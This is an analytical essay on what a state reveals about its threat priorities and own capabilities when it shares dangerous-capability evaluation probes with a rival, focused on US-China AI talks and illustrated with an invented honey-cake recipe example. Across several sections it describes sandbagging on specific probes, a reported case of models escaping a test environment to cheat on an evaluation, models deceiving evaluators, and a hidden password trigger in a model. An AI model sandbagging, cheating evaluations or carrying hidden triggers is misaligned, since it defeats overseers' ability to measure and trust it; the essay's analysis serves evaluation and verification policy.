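# What a State Gives Away When It Shares Dangerous-Capability Probes with a Rival

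## Dangerous-capability probes and why a state might show them to a rival

A dangerous-capability probe is a task that a tester gives an AI model to find out whether the model has a particular harmful ability, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. The term covers the question and everything the tester needs to run it and score the answer. AI companies and government institutes already use such tasks, usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. A state that fears a rival's model, or has an agreement with the rival about which abilities such models are allowed to have, could also choose a set of secret probes, put them to the model and judge the answers. That state is the verifier, and the rival is the tested state.

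The verifier wants a verdict, such as "above the agreed threshold", but may reveal information in getting it. The tested state can infer from the choice of probes which dangers the verifier worries about most and how it ranks them. It can also estimate the verifier's own capabilities from the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the verifier's solutions. Some probes also contain technical content that would help whoever holds it cause the harm the test is about.

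A state might accept these drawbacks because a rival's model can do damage across borders. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has reason to worry about American models too. The US-funded broadcaster VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. It is unclear whether testing beforehand would have given warning of either incident.

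### The parts of a probe

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, calls an ability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Under this definition, an impressive ability isn't necessarily dangerous. The designer of a probe therefore has to specify a harmful outcome, who might cause it, and the obstacle the model might remove for them.

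A harmless invented case shows what this involves. Suppose a state is proud of a honey cake whose recipe only a few of its bakers know, and fears that a rival's AI model could work out the recipe for any home baker who asked. The state writes a probe, which has six parts:

- The task text is what the model receives: a photograph of a slice, the list of ingredients from the box, three laboratory measurements of the crumb, and an instruction to write a recipe that a home baker could follow.
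- The test environment is the software in which the model works. Here it is a simulated kitchen. The model submits a recipe, and the program returns the height, moisture and colour of the cake that would come out of the oven.
- The reference answer is the true recipe, with a scoring guide that sets how far a model's version may depart from it. It includes the one step that outsiders never guess, a two-day rest for the dough.
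- The elicitation method is whatever the tester does to draw out the model's best performance: a prompt that tells it to work through the cake layer by layer, access to a database of food chemistry, perhaps some extra training on ordinary cake recipes.
- The pass mark is the score at which the tester concludes that the model has the ability, say seven good recipes in ten attempts.
- The transcript is the full record of the run, with everything the model wrote and every use it made of the simulated kitchen. It comes into being only when the test takes place.

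The elicitation method matters because, according to CSIS, a model's performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time, the user's expertise and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model act in several steps. The model might produce two good recipes in ten when asked a bare question, and eight in ten when given the database. A verifier that puts too little effort into elicitation will therefore underestimate what a determined user could get from the model.

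Chance also affects whether a model reaches the pass mark. If the ten attempts are independent, a model that succeeds half the time will reach the mark of seven in about 17% of tests, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time will miss it in about 12%. More attempts at the same task reduce both errors, but they don't show whether the model is good at making honey cakes in general or only at this one. To find that out, the verifier needs more tasks, so it has to send more of them to the rival.

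Even if a model clearly passes a probe, that doesn't show it can help someone cause the harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself. A verifier who calls a model dangerous because it can help people write a protocol therefore has to argue that it can also help them carry it out.

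### Why probes are secret, and why they have to travel

A developer that knows a test can train its model for it. Developers are usually tempted to inflate benchmark scores, but when a high score would bring restrictions, they have a reason to lower it. Deliberate underperformance of this kind, by a model or its developer, is called sandbagging. A developer that had the honey cake probe could train its model to fail that one question while leaving it able to reconstruct every other cake in the shop. Even if the developer knew only that the pass mark was seven, it could aim for five or six, which would look much more like an honest result than zero.

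Test material can also leak without the developer deciding to cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's preliminary account, as reported by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This happened in one company's own testing and isn't evidence of how a government would behave, but it means a verifier has to keep its reference answers from both the model and the people who run it.

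So the verifier has good reason to keep its probes secret, but it cannot test a rival's model without running them on it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the verifier can download the model and test it on its own computers. Otherwise, the model runs on computers that the tested state or its companies control, and whoever operates them can ordinarily read what goes into the model and what comes out. Running a probe there may produce a verdict, but the verifier can no longer be sure that the same probe will work next time.

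### Four moments at which information can pass

The verifier can start giving away information before anyone runs a test, while the two states negotiate which abilities the probes may cover. Suppose the verifier asks to test "baking", gives up bread without much argument, and then refuses to sign anything that leaves out honey cakes. The rival has now learned something about the verifier's priorities, although it has seen no task text and the talks may still fail. Vaguer terms would reveal less, but they would also weaken the test. CSIS wants an evaluation to measure, among other things, the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has and the bottleneck that the model removes. Each of these, once written into an agreement, would show the rival fairly precisely what the verifier fears.

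Running the test exposes more, because the task text has to reach the model, along with any prompts, tools or training data used for elicitation. The verifier can keep the reference answer and the pass mark at home if it scores the transcripts there. This protects less when the test environment does some of the scoring. The simulated kitchen has to contain rules about how honey cakes behave, and an engineer with a copy of it could try thousands of recipes until one came out right, including the two-day rest. If the model succeeds, the transcript also leaves a correct recipe on the tested state's machines. That state could have got the recipe from its own model at any time, but it may not have thought to ask.

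If the verifier announces only a yes or no, the verdict carries at most one bit of information. A score for each task reveals much more, especially if the tested state kept the transcripts and can see which answers earned credit. Repeated testing also reveals more, because a developer that can submit one revised model after another, and learn each time whether it passed, can gradually work out the passing threshold.

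Finally, the verifier may disclose the probes afterwards. A government told that its model is over the threshold may well reject the finding and demand the evidence, and other governments may want to see it before they take sides. American government evaluators have already published assessments of Chinese models, though an assessment can describe a test without reproducing it. Fully disclosing the honey cake probe would reveal the task, the recipe and the pass mark, and the verifier would have to write a new probe. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditing, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. That is sensible advice for a company dealing with its own government, but a rival that suspects the verdict is political may not accept such limited disclosure.

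### Where the United States and China stand

China and the United States, the two states for which the question is most pressing, have begun to talk about testing. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, both governments published the results of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version, published in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists the same two items but uses the Trump administration's preferred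 term, "super intelligence". Neither text mentions testing models.

In prepared remarks in New York on 10 November, nine days before a summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is an American official's expectation, and he did not specify what the practices would be.

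Exchanging testing practices reveals much less than exchanging probes. Two governments can tell each other how many attempts they give a model, how they isolate the test environment or how they train their graders without revealing any tasks. In the example, the verifier would explain that it uses a simulated kitchen and ten attempts, but would not share the photograph or the recipe. Elicitation is harder to separate from the probes, because a technique for getting the best performance out of a model is both a testing practice and part of a probe. A state that learns a better technique can use it to get more out of its own models, for any purpose.

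Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the English account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The agency's Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions testing or a session of the new dialogue. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

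The most definite result from Shenzhen concerned military decisions that use AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Probes would be little help in checking the agreement, because it limits what armies do with a model, while a probe measures what the model can do.

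The public record of these talks through late November includes an expected exchange of testing practices but no mention of the two governments sharing probes, the actual test tasks. The next occasion for talks is probably the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time this year.

Specialists who spoke before the Shenzhen meeting had modest hopes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, VOA reported. Others told VOA that a first exchange about incidents, safety practices and each side's assessment of AI risks would count as a success. A candid assessment of AI risks would itself disclose some of a government's threat priorities. An incident notice need not contain anything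 as sensitive as a probe, but Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that even the incident channel would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

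## What the choice of probes reveals about the verifier's fears

Writing a probe takes expert time, and a state is unlikely to spend much of it on dangers that don't worry it. A set of probes is therefore better evidence of a government's threat priorities than a speech, which takes little effort. The rival can see which subjects the tasks cover, how many tasks each subject has, and how specific they are. If it also learns the pass marks, it can see how much ability the verifier will tolerate in each area.

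### What ten probes can show

Suppose the state with the honey cake guards three more recipes, for a blue cheese, a plum jam and a pickle, and worries most about one of the four. The rival doesn't know which, so it gives each a 25% chance. It does know that, on average, half the state's probes are about the recipe the state worries about most and a sixth are about each of the others. The state sends ten probes, six about the cake, two about the cheese, one about the jam and one about the pickle.

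A cake probe is three times as likely to turn up if the cake is the chief worry (one chance in two) as if it isn't (one in six). Each cake probe therefore multiplies the weight on the cake by three, and the same holds for the other recipes:

- cake: 3⁶ = 729
- cheese: 3² = 9
- jam: 3¹ = 3
- pickle: 3¹ = 3

The weights add up to 744, so the rival's belief that the cake is the main worry rises from 25% to 729/744, or about 98%. We can also measure the rival's uncertainty in bits, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Four equally likely recipes give 2 bits, the same as two tosses of a fair coin. After the ten probes, about 0.17 bits remain.

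The 98% figure depends on the rule the state uses to divide its probes among its worries. If it gave 40% to the chief worry and 20% to each of the others, each probe would only double the weight on the worry it tests, and the same ten probes would bring the rival to about 89%. A real rival would have to guess the rule and allow for more mundane explanations, such as that cake probes are easy to write or that the state had six left over from last year.

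A real test set shows how much these explanations matter. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,235 tasks that the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute use to see whether models comply with harmful requests. The tasks measure willingness rather than ability, but a reader can sort them the same way as capability probes. There are 389 tasks on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 382 on crime, 370 on political violence and only 94 on leaks of sensitive information. Because 739 of the tasks came from an earlier set, these shares partly reflect what was already available, and the small number on leaks may not mean that South Korea worries little about them.

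### Pass marks, scoring and detail

The scoring in the Korean set gives a different impression of leaks than the number of tasks does. Korean policy experts assigned each kind of harmful answer a weight from one to three. Disclosing secret intelligence, such as the location of a hidden facility, gets a three, the same as giving instructions for turning a hazardous material into a weapon.

Pass marks can also give away a ranking. If the honey cake state tolerates six good cake recipes in ten attempts but raises the alarm at a single good cheese, the rival may reasonably suspect that the cheese matters more, even though it has only two probes. Scoring the answers at home won't keep the pass marks secret if the two states have to agree on them first.

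The details of a probe can reveal more than its subject. Everyone may know that the state is anxious about its honey cake, but if a probe describes a former apprentice who has the ingredients but no thermometer, the rival also learns whom the state fears and what it thinks is stopping him. American negotiators met a similar difficulty in the SALT II arms-control talks of the 1970s, where asking for exactly the missile-test data they needed would have shown what they were watching for. A probe aimed at a suspected weakness in the rival's model also reveals that suspicion to the rival.

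The verifier could write vaguer tasks, but it might get a different result. More than half the Korean set, 670 tasks, refers to particular people, institutions or places. The team wrote versions of these with American and with Korean settings, each in both languages. Lee and colleagues found that models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean, and that for some models a Korean setting partly undid this effect. The finding concerns refusals and may not carry over to tests of ability. Still, a verifier that replaces its own ports and power stations with invented ones can't assume the score will stay the same.

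### What a missing subject suggests

If a lesser worry gets a sixth of the probes on average, a set of ten will contain none about it 16% of the time by chance. For a set of thirty, the figure is only about 0.4%, so the rival can assume the gap isn't due to chance, but it still won't know the reason. The verifier may consider the danger remote, may never have thought of it, may lack the experts to write a test, or may have the ability itself and prefer not to draw attention to it.

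The rival can use a gap in the probes without knowing why it exists. A model could become dangerous in the untested area without being flagged, and if the verifier has overlooked that danger, its defences against it may be weak too. In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper on what unofficial US-China dialogues can discuss without leaking secrets, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that a country that reveals an AI-related vulnerability gives its rivals something to target. A gap is most informative when the verifier has spoken publicly about the danger. If the honey cake state had given a dozen speeches on jam and then sent no jam probes, the rival would have good reason to wonder why.

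### How much both states have already said

Much of what the probes' subjects would reveal is already public. In September 2026 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, drawn up under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. The framework warns in its preface that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether people will still be able to foresee and control where the technology goes. It later describes models that deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities, and models that break out of test environments and intrude into real systems. A Chinese probe on any of these subjects would surprise few people in Washington.

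The framework is guidance, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, and gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to continued access to a model during training. It is also very broad. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning, and what we..."), it covers the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss and adds threats to state ideology, cognitive warfare and the loss of cultural diversity. It even lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, which no probe could test a model for. A set of probes has to leave out most of this list, so the choice of probes can show which of the published fears the government takes most seriously.

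Chinese officials have published shorter lists too. State security minister Chen Yixin named six AI risks in a magazine article, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* ("Security minister lists AI's 'six big risks', including effects on political security and mass leaks"). He lists political security first and cyberattack second, and under cyberattack he names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. That is fairly specific for a public text, though the rest of the government may order the risks differently.

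Revisions also show how worries change. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in the previous year's version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says the new version puts more emphasis on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It now lists them as a separate risk. A verifier that changed its probes every year would give its rival a similar record of its worries, but couldn't choose how they were worded.

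US Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May 2026 that the US and China should keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. By September he was also naming uncontrollable agents as a concern, The Indian Express reports. American companies have published far more detail than officials give in such remarks. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, traces four versions of the framework since May 2024. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, none of them Chinese, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

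These policies show what companies fear, which helps Beijing guess what Washington fears, though it can't be sure that Washington ranks the dangers in the same order. Suppose the rival was already 90% sure from speeches and documents that the honey cake was the chief worry, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other recipes. Its uncertainty before the test would be about 0.63 bits instead of 2, and the probes could remove at most that much on average.

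This discount applies to broad subjects. The Chinese framework warns that AI makes complex cyberattacks easier to carry out, but the passage doesn't specify which Chinese networks its authors expect to fail first. A good probe on the same subject might have to identify those networks.

### Harmless probes that add up to a secret

A set of probes might give away a scenario even if no single probe does. Intelligence officials call this the mosaic problem. Suppose the honey cake state sends three probes among many. In one, the model must plan the quickest route between two towns. In another, it must work out from a staff rota when a warehouse has only one person on duty, and in the third, it must explain how the lock on a common type of refrigerated van works. None of them mentions cake, but a rival that knows the bakery moves its dough between those two towns at night can guess that the state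 fears a robbery on the road.

An official who clears the probes one at a time won't notice what they reveal in combination, and there are many combinations to check. Ten probes make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a set of 24 makes 276 pairs. A better check is to give the whole set to colleagues who don't know the state's priorities and ask them to guess what those priorities are. But these colleagues have only the probes, while the rival may also have last year's set, some procurement notices and whatever its spies have found. The verifier can therefore find some dangerous combinations this way, but it can never be sure it has found them all.

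### Equal numbers and decoys

The obvious way to hide a priority is to send the same number of probes in every area. If the state still wants six on the cake, it needs six on each of the other recipes, which makes 24 instead of ten. The 14 extra probes are decoys, included to mislead the rival about the state's priorities. The state might hope to get by with fewer decoys. The table shows what the rival would believe if it kept using the original rule and didn't suspect any padding.

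| Cake, cheese, jam, pickle | Probes in all | Belief that cake is the chief worry | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 98% | 0.17 bits |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 18 | 75% | 1.21 bits |
| 6, 5, 5, 5 | 21 | 50% | 1.79 bits |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 25% | 2 bits |

The first eight decoys still leave the cake at 75%. A rival that suspected padding might do better than the table indicates, since a set of 6, 5, 5 and 5 looks like someone ran out of decoys. Even 24 probes hide only the ranking, so the rival still learns which four recipes are on the list.

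The state could keep to ten probes and spread them evenly, two or three to a recipe, but it would then test the cake less well. Suppose the rival's model can solve 30% of possible cake tasks. Six independent tasks would catch at least one success 88% of the time, compared with 66% for three tasks and 51% for two.

Decoys take a lot of work because each has to look as if the state cared about it. If the cake probes come with a simulated kitchen and the pickle probes with a single line of text, the rival will know which to ignore. Some of that work is still useful, since a properly made pickle probe does test for pickles and might turn up something the state hadn't expected. Hiding a specific scenario takes more work. The state would need nineteen other routes that look equally worth robbing to bring the rival's chance of picking the real van route down to 5%.

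A convincing decoy can also do harm. Guest and Williams point out that if participants in a dialogue stress AI-designed bioweapons, their counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that capabilities in that area have increased. A decoy on the same subject could falsely alarm a rival, which might respond with its own research.

### When it helps to show a fear

The verifier may be better off if its rival knows what it fears, although the discussion so far has treated revealing a fear as a loss. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion argues that each side needs to see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it. Otherwise, she writes, suspicion becomes an excuse for reckless acceleration. Guest and Williams also think that when each side knows the other shares its concerns, it is less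 likely to mistake the other for a reckless actor. Chris McGuire, who is otherwise pessimistic about US-China talks, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reports.

How much a rival gains from learning what the verifier fears depends on the fear. A model that deceives its evaluators or escapes from its test environment threatens the developer's own country too, so the rival gains little by knowing that the verifier is worried about it. Guest and Williams accordingly count technical details of tests for abilities that help AI systems evade oversight among the safer things to share. But if the verifier fears that the rival itself will use a model against a particular port, a probe about that port could help the rival choose a target.

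To reassure a rival, a state mostly needs to share the broad subjects of its probes, which both governments have largely published. The rival may still not be reassured. The Korea Times describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Someone who believes this will expect restrictions on whatever the United States lists as a fear.

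The rival can also use the verifier's revealed fears to direct its own safety work, and the details help with this. A developer that learns that foreigners worry about honey cake could train its model to refuse all requests for the recipe, which is what the verifier wanted. But the same details would let the developer make the model sandbag on only the six cake probes.

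## What probes reveal about the verifier's own abilities

To score a probe, the verifier needs a way to recognise a right answer. The rival can therefore estimate what the verifier's experts or AI models can do from the hardest task in the set and its answer. Other parts of a probe may be directly useful to the rival, which could learn a better way of working with its own models, find a flaw in widely used software, or discover that one of its engineers has been talking to foreigners.

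### What a hard task shows

The honey cake probe reveals little about the skill of the state that wrote it, because that state's bakers invented the recipe and no chemist had to work it out. Suppose the state instead sent a photograph of the rival's almond tart, whose recipe is just as secret, and could grade the answers correctly. The rival would conclude that either the state's chemists or models can reconstruct a recipe from a finished tart, or someone in the rival's bakery leaked it.

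The task text alone is weaker evidence of the verifier's abilities, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The software that runs a cyber probe can detect that a model has broken into a simulated network even if nobody on the verifier's staff knows how to do it. The rival learns more from a scoring guide that gives partial credit for each step, since someone must have worked out the steps.

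The rival could try to estimate the verifier's limit, meaning the hardest task it can solve. Suppose the rival receives ten probes with working answers, and the hardest would take a skilled person 40 hours. If the probes were a random sample of the tasks the verifier can solve, and those tasks were spread evenly in difficulty from trivial up to the limit, the hardest probe would on average be at 10/11 of the limit. The rival's best guess is therefore 40 × 11/10, or 44 hours. A limit of 80 hours would be very unlikely, because all ten probes would have to come from the easier half of the range, which has a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

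A real verifier picks tasks near the agreed threshold rather than at random, and it may withhold its hardest ones. If it does, the rival learns only that the verifier's ceiling is at least 40 hours, and even that assumes the verifier didn't get the answer from an ally or a published paper. If the threshold is 20 hours, the verifier can leave out the 40-hour task and still get its verdict, though it won't learn how far the model exceeds the threshold.

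### Elicitation methods that the rival can reuse

A developer that sees how the verifier draws out a model's best performance can use the same methods on its own models right away. It can copy prompts and scaffolds unchanged, and add any elicitation training data to its own training set.

The scoring software may be even more useful. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that an evaluation of a model's ability to help with offensive cyber operations could also help train that ability into a model. Using reinforcement learning, the developer would let the model attempt the task many times in the simulated test environment, have the software score each attempt, and adjust the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

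RAND concedes that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and would probably discover most of these techniques anyway. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, so it considers it safer for the two countries to cooperate on incident reporting and risk management than on technical methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also lists a relative gain in the rival's capabilities among the risks of cooperation.

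If the verifier keeps its best elicitation method to itself, it is more likely to clear a dangerous model. A model that succeeds 80% of the time under good elicitation will usually reach a pass mark of seven successes in ten attempts. If the verifier asks only the bare question and the success rate falls to 20%, the same model will reach that mark less than once in a thousand tests.

A method that is already public might raise the success rate to 50%. The model would still usually miss a mark of seven, but the verifier could lower the mark to four, and the model would reach that 83% of the time. To choose the mark sensibly, the verifier has to know how much its secret method adds to the public one. It can measure the difference on its own country's models, but the rival's model may respond differently.

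### Would the rival train on the transcripts?

American officials would probably expect a Chinese developer to use whatever it received. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

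The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique. They object to its scale, and to the use of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", to get around American companies' regional restrictions and safeguards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but doesn't direct.

China denied the accusation the next day, and its commerce ministry called it groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training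 their models on Chinese examples, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* in The Straits Times.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest copying but don't prove it, because the web is full of text in which chatbots introduce themselves, and a model can learn such a sentence without anyone setting out to copy another model.

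If the accusation is true, these companies have the staff, software and motive to turn foreign models' answers into training data. But the answers in a probe transcript come from the rival's own model, and a developer gains little by training a model on its own unmarked answers. It gains more if it knows which answers the verifier marked correct, because it can then train on those alone.

A set of probes also produces far fewer transcripts than attacks on commercial models have involved. Just Security reports that in February Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. A set of 24 probes with ten attempts each produces 240 transcripts, so the Gemini attack was about 400 times as large. But a developer that also has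 the scoring software can make as many further attempts as it likes, so the probes may still be useful for training.

If one of the verifier's own models takes part in the test, the risk is closer to the one the US agencies describe. An American model that advises the Chinese model during elicitation, or comments on its answers, leaves text in the transcript. The most valuable part would be its reasoning, because reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop. A smaller model can also learn to imitate it from worked examples, as the Jamestown Foundation explains. The agencies advise companies to limit the depth of reasoning they show to suspected copiers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A verifier could likewise give a score without explaining it.

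The agencies' list of copied skills includes coding, reasoning and customer service, but does not mention dangerous-capability tests. US officials do allege in their statement that distillation improves Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026). The article adds that Reuters reported in July that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on American models' outputs. But White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026).

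The accusation didn't stop the two governments from opening their AI dialogue later that month. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group thought distillation could come up at later meetings, once there was more trust, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

### Undisclosed flaws in cyber probes

A cyber probe is most convincing if the model can't have read the solution anywhere. The verifier can ensure this by building the probe on a zero-day, a flaw in real software that neither the software's maker nor the public knows about. Once the probe runs on the rival's computers, the rival may learn of the flaw too. It could then protect its own systems, attack other people's, and search its old network logs for signs that the verifier has already used the flaw against it.

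The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, to decide whether to disclose such flaws. When a government agency learns of a new flaw, officials weigh telling the maker, who can then repair it, against keeping it for intelligence or other operations. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The White House published the policy after allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government had withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The National Security Agency, which could use such flaws in its own operations, acts as the secretariat.

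The government disclosed 39 flaws under the process in fiscal 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. It doesn't know how many the makers have repaired, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the law published by GovInfo, the number of flaws submitted for review goes in a classified report, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were most of them or a small fraction. Loopholes in the process also keep some flaws from reaching the reviewers, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

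If the United States put an undisclosed software flaw in a probe, it would lose the secret, and the software's maker still wouldn't know what to repair. It could warn the maker first, but then it would have to run the test soon, before a description of the flaw entered the next model's training data. It could instead write a program for the test and plant a flaw in it. This would reveal nothing about real software, but the United States would then have to show that the planted flaw is as hard to find as a real one.

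Since 1 September 2021, China has required the maker of a network product to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The same rules forbid people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. This evidence is circumstantial, since it concerns who had access to the reports and when the attacks increased.

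If an American probe exposed a flaw in a Chinese company's product and the company heard of it, the ministry could have the details within two days. The rules could also make it harder for China to act as a verifier, because a Chinese institute would apparently need an exemption before it could send a probe that relies on an undisclosed flaw to test an American model.

### Probes that expose a source

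A probe can also show that the verifier has inside knowledge of the rival's model. Suppose the rival's developer has hidden a password in its model, a line from an old song that makes the model output any recipe it has learned. Only three engineers know the line. If it appears in one of the verifier's probes, the developer will know that the password has leaked and can question the engineers and inspect their computers.

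Decoys help little here, because the rival already knows the password and doesn't have to guess which line is real. If there are a million plausible lines and the verifier sends twenty, the chance of including the password by luck is only one in 50,000, so the developer won't believe it was a coincidence.

Intelligence services face the same problem whenever they act on secret information or publish it. They compare what they would gain with what they would stop learning if the target found the source, a calculation known as intelligence gain and loss. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that the Soviet government was lying about the incident. Green and Long (2017) suggest in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the risk was acceptable because the ability to intercept low-level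 voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and because it would have been expensive for the Soviets to change their procedures and encryption.

A verifier with a well-placed informant has more to lose. It might first look for another way to learn the same fact, such as trying many prompts on a public version of the model until one unlocks the recipes. It could then show the rival how it found the password. The search takes time and may fail, and some weaknesses will appear only in unreleased versions.

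### When it pays to reveal an ability

Green and Long (2020), two political scientists, return to the problem in *Conceal or Reveal?*, a longer study of military capabilities that work only while they are secret. If a state reveals such a capability, its rival may find a countermeasure, but a hidden capability won't deter the rival. Green and Long argue that revealing can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, whereas most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to do it. They expect a state to reveal a capability when the rival is unlikely to respond effectively and either others could duplicate the capability or the state has a substitute for it. They support this with a case study of American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

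An undisclosed software flaw is a poor choice to reveal on both counts, because the verifier may have no second flaw as good and the rival can often protect itself with a software update. A close Cold War parallel is CANOPY WING, an alleged American electronic warfare programme against Soviet command systems. Green and Long call it an easy and obvious case for concealment because the Soviets could fairly cheaply have repaired the weaknesses it exploited.

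The verifier gives up almost nothing by showing a scaffold that a dozen laboratories already use. Revealing expertise may also do it fairly little harm. A rival that sees the verifier solve a 40-hour task can't match that ability with an update, and has to train better experts or build better models. The rival may also become more cautious. If the task was to find a hidden ability in a model, the rival has reason to think its own sandbagging might be noticed.

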